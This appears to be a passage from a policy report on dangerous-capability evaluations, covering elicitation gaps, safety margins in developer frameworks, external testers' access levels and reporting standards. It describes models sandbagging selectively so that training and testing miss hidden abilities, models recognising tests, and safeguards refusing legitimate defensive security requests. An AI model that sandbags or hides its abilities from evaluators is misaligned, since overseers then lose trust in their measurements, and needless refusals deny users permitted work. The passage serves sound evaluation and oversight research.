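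AISI says that elicitation methods are "often inconsistent and poorly transferable across models and tasks", so a checklist can standardise how carefully researchers work but can't give them a method that works on every model. The prompt or scaffold that worked best on the last model is only a starting point for the next. AISI also treats the more intuitive parts of the work as evolving norms, so results still depend partly on the researchers' skill. Its account of the protocol includes no measurement of how much the protocol narrows the differences between models.

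How much effort evaluators need to make depends on the attacker. AISI considers how well different malicious actors could apply elicitation techniques, whether they know enough about the subject to write good prompts and judge the answers, and how much computing power they have. For example, an attacker with little money may not be able to afford a setup in which several copies of a model criticise each other.

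### What a user could extract and what a model might do

Redwood Research separates two purposes of elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation estimates the most a human adversary could get out of a model. Generalization-bounding elicitation estimates the most the model itself might do once deployed, when some input could bring out behaviour that never appeared in testing.

Redwood considers the human bound easier to judge because it requires comparing only labour and skill. A red team of 100 full-time contractors probably outnumbers the lone terrorists who might misuse a model, and its members are probably more skilled. The bound fails if attackers later get better tools than the red team had, and no red team can match the work of all the researchers who will improve scaffolds and fine-tuning methods after a release. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can repeat the tests as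 methods advance and respond if the results worsen. If it publishes the weights, it can still repeat the tests but can't recall the copies, so it has to forecast the improvements before release.

The red team's advantage over attackers may also vary by model. A team that has spent years working on one company's models could outperform attackers on those models but do no better than attackers on an unfamiliar one.

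A larger red team helps much less with the generalization bound, because the model may be withholding its ability. When evaluators prompt a helpful-only model, Redwood's argument depends on how widely the model underperforms. A general reluctance to do harmful tasks would show up during helpful-only training, which would probably remove it. But a model that underperformed only on a few strategically important tasks might never show this during that training, so the developer would need separate evidence that such selective sandbagging is unlikely.

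When Redwood published the essay, its author thought that models could not yet sandbag selectively, and that prompting a helpful-only model would be enough if developers could show they lacked this ability. That is harder to argue now that OpenAI says it probably could not catch GPT-6 Astra sandbagging covertly.

Fine-tuning on the dangerous task itself gives a stronger bound, but only if the model also underperforms on the training tasks. In one of Redwood's examples, a developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains on five and tests on the other five. If the model underperforms on only one task and that task is in the test set, the training may not correct the underperformance. Training can also miss rare underperformance, because it has little effect on the average result that training improves.

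The training examples may also be a poor guide. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human participants. An agent that learned to imitate people might therefore do worse than it would using its own strategy, and the evaluator would underestimate its abilities. This error would vary in size between models, since some work more like people than others.

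### Safety margins in current policies

A developer can allow for hidden ability by acting before a model's measured score reaches the level of concern. The safety margin is the distance between the score that triggers action and the level of concern. It may have to cover the elicitation gap and any improvement in the model before the next test.

Anthropic's 2023 policy called for a sixfold buffer and for using 1% of compute on elicitation. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company dropped both figures in October 2024 because specific methods can quickly become outdated. It replaced them with general requirements to match the effort of likely adversaries and to estimate informally how further research would change the results. Anthropic added that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict the precise buffer a model needs. The version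 in force since July 2026 gives no numerical margin and relies on detailed risk reports every three to six months.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "alert thresholds" to warn that a model may reach a critical capability level before its next full assessment. The company says it may test more often or move these thresholds if rapid progress makes its "safety buffer" inadequate. It also says its evaluations must be conservative because other people may put much more effort into eliciting a capability than it does. It makes an exception for machine learning research, where it does not expect any outside group to try much harder than its own staff.

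OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company incorporates "appropriate safety margins" but doesn't give their size. OpenAI has also treated some models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they were. It did so again in August 2026, when its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. Later that month, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of frontier reinforcement learning to strengthen safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The pause followed the Hugging Face incident as well as the evidence about Astra, so caution about a test result was not the only reason for it.

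The advantage of this rule is that weaker evidence leads to more caution. But it works only if evaluators recognise that the evidence is weak. If they wrongly believe their test would have detected the capability, they will conclude from a low score that the model lacks it.

European law adds requirements about effort. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is voluntary, but that companies can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

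Appendix 3.2 of the Code comes closest to addressing the elicitation gap. It requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model, and match the abilities of people who might misuse the model (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, 2025). Signatories must also set and justify measurable thresholds for acceptable risk (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation*, 2025). METR's (2025) template for company policies follows the Code and includes "appropriate safety margins".

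None of this wording gives a number, so an outsider can't check whether a margin is wide enough.

### Whether one margin can serve every model

Suppose a model needs stronger safeguards once it can do 60 of 100 hazardous tasks. The table shows when two models would get those safeguards under two score thresholds, ignoring random variation in scores.

| Score that triggers safeguards | Model with a detection probability of 0.9 | Model with a detection probability of 0.4 |
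|---|---|---|
| 54 | When it can do 60 tasks | Never |
| 24 | When it can do 27 tasks | When it can do 60 tasks |

A threshold of 54 is right for the first model but never triggers safeguards for the second, which scores about 40 at most. A threshold of 24 triggers safeguards for the second model in time but restricts the first when its capability is less than half the level of concern.

Anthropic's old buffer would have had a similar problem if we read it as a sixfold difference in training compute. The buffer would have covered only the lower end of the five- to twentyfold range that AISI cites for gains from elicitation, even if the model had not improved before its next test.

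A developer could instead base each model's margin on evidence about that model. A model needs a wide margin if its score rose sharply when testers removed refusals or fine-tuned it, and was still rising when they stopped. A narrower margin may be reasonable if the score hardly moved under several quite different methods, although they could all have missed the same ability.

No practical margin works for a model that refuses every task, so developers need to remove refusals before they apply a margin. A tester without a helpful-only version of the model can't remove them reliably, so the margin should also depend on the tester's access.

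### What different kinds of access reveal

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) classifies the access that developers could give to outside testers. It defines black-box access as the ability to send prompts and read the output. Grey-box access adds fine-tuning and a limited view of the model's internal workings, and white-box access adds a full view of those workings and more control over training.

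| Access | What testers can learn | Source of difference it helps with |
|---|---|---|
| Text only, from the released model | What the model does under different prompts and scaffolds | Test setup |
| The model's written reasoning, with outside filters switched off | Whether some failures were refusals | Refusals |
| A helpful-only version | What the model does with little refusal training | Refusals |
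| Fine-tuning | Whether a little training brings out more ability | Unequal training, suppressed knowledge, some sandbagging |
| Probabilities of possible outputs | How likely the model was to give an answer, with fewer samples | None directly, but estimates become more precise |
| Full internal activity | Possible signs of concealed ability | Sandbagging, though with false alarms in the auditing game |

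Charnock and colleagues classify access to a helpful-only version of a model as black-box access, because testers still see only text. Using this version can avoid most refusals, but prompting it may still fail to reveal suppressed knowledge, as with some of Che and colleagues' unlearned models.

The taxonomy combines model access with information and time to make three levels.

| Level | Model access | Time for testing |
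|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including a helpful-only version and the model's reasoning | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, control of generation settings and output probabilities | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Adds internal activity and custom training methods | More than 20 business days |

Charnock and colleagues regard AL1 as the minimum under the EU Code and suggest it for minor updates and low-risk models. They suggest AL2 for models much more capable than their predecessors, and AL3 when the decision to release a model depends on the evaluation results. The Code specifies only "appropriate" access, so these levels are Charnock and colleagues' interpretation, and they acknowledge that others may read the Code differently.

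Outside testers have often had much less time than this. AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a few days, testers can run the prompts and scaffolds they already have, but they can rarely build new ones or repeat failed tests. Short deadlines therefore weaken an evaluation most when the model responds badly to the existing prompts and scaffolds.

Testers also need information, such as the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and the results of internal tests. The system prompt can show that a model failed a task because it was told to decline, not because it lacked the ability. But documents can't fully replace access to the model. Under Anthropic's policy, external reviewers receive a nearly complete risk report and have 30 days to comment. The policy doesn't guarantee that they can test the model, so they could find a flaw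 in Anthropic's reasoning but might not discover that the model's scores understated its abilities.

### What published evaluations leave out

Even a careful evaluation is hard to interpret if the report omits the method. For *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor searched 112,303 records of academic papers from 2022 to 2026 and found 18,574 papers that evaluated language models on practical tasks in fields such as medicine, law and coding. A language model extracted details from these papers, and human coders checked a sample.

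Only 18.4% of the papers with available full text gave the date of the evaluation. Without the date, a reader may not know which version of a model the researchers tested, since developers can update a service without changing its name. Among full-text papers on models with a reasoning mode, 21.2% reported whether it was on. Roughly half of the abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general rather than about the models tested.

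The audit also found that the typical paper tested a model well behind the best one available. On an index where GPT-5 scores 150, the median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. This median is uncertain because Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate most of the evaluation dates. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points.

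Several small omissions can together hide a large loss of performance. The audit gives an example with nine aspects of an evaluation, such as tools, scaffolding and reasoning. If each one independently reduces performance by 5%, the model shows 63% of what it could do, and at 10% each, it shows 39%. In practice the losses would interact, and a strong scaffold might make up for a weak prompt, but a reader can't estimate the total without knowing the settings.

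These percentages describe academic papers, so they may not apply to the system cards in which developers report dangerous capabilities. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any evaluations, so missing details don't show that a result was wrong. They propose a 13-item reporting checklist that includes the model version, date, prompts, tools and reasoning mode. Those details identify the test method, but evaluators also need results such as refusal rates and the gain from better elicitation to estimate how likely the method is to detect a dangerous capability.

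### Cost, security and exaggerated danger

Adapting every test to every model would be expensive, and developers would have to repeat the work for each release. The Frontier Model Forum describes a cheaper sequence, in which developers begin with benchmarks and move to costlier assessments only if a model might be near a threshold. This is sensible if the early benchmarks have a wide safety margin. Otherwise, developers will never run the better tests on a model whose benchmark scores understate its capabilities. Redwood also accepts simplified methods for now, if developers state their approximations clearly and have good reasons for them.

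Wider access creates security risks. A dishonest tester could misuse a helpful-only model, and leaked test results could help attackers find weaknesses in safeguards. Output probabilities can reveal some details of a model's design. Charnock and colleagues reply that testers can work through a controlled interface or at the developer's offices, without holding a copy of the model. Developers can also give each tester only the access the work requires, log what they do and close their accounts automatically.

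That reply is persuasive for fine-tuning, which developers have offered to outsiders before, and Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 "clearly within reach". It is less persuasive for AL3, because outside evaluators have not tried white-box access on closed models and the tools that might make it more secure are still cumbersome. Supervising testers would also take developers' staff time, although common standards and a single contact person would reduce the burden.

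Best-effort testing can also exaggerate danger. Skilled testers may bring out an ability that no likely attacker could reach, or teach the model something new by fine-tuning it. The resulting safeguards could block legitimate work, such as the defensive cybersecurity requests that models refused in the student competition. Evaluators can limit overestimates by matching their effort to a specific attacker and reporting how much work each result took. A success that took weeks of expert fine-tuning is strong evidence of what a well-funded group with the model's weights could do, but weak evidence of what a novice with a chat window could do. More time and access can also reduce overestimates, because testers can repeat surprising successes and check for cheating.

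### What an evaluation report should state

A reader can judge how likely an evaluation was to find a capability if the report includes:

- the exact model version and test dates, and whether testers used the released model, a helpful-only version or a fine-tuned one
- the prompts, scaffold, tools, reasoning setting and token budget, and how much work went into adapting them to this model
- the number of runs and the result on each task, with hazardous details removed
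- how many runs ended in a refusal, a technical fault, an exhausted budget or cheating, and how the evaluator scored them
- the scores from the standard method and the best one, and whether performance was still improving when testing stopped
- what access, information and time the testers had
- any signs that the model recognised the test or underperformed, and what the testers did about them
- how often the same method revealed known abilities in model organisms, and how often it gave false positives
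- the level of concern, the safety margin, and the evidence that the margin is wide enough for this model
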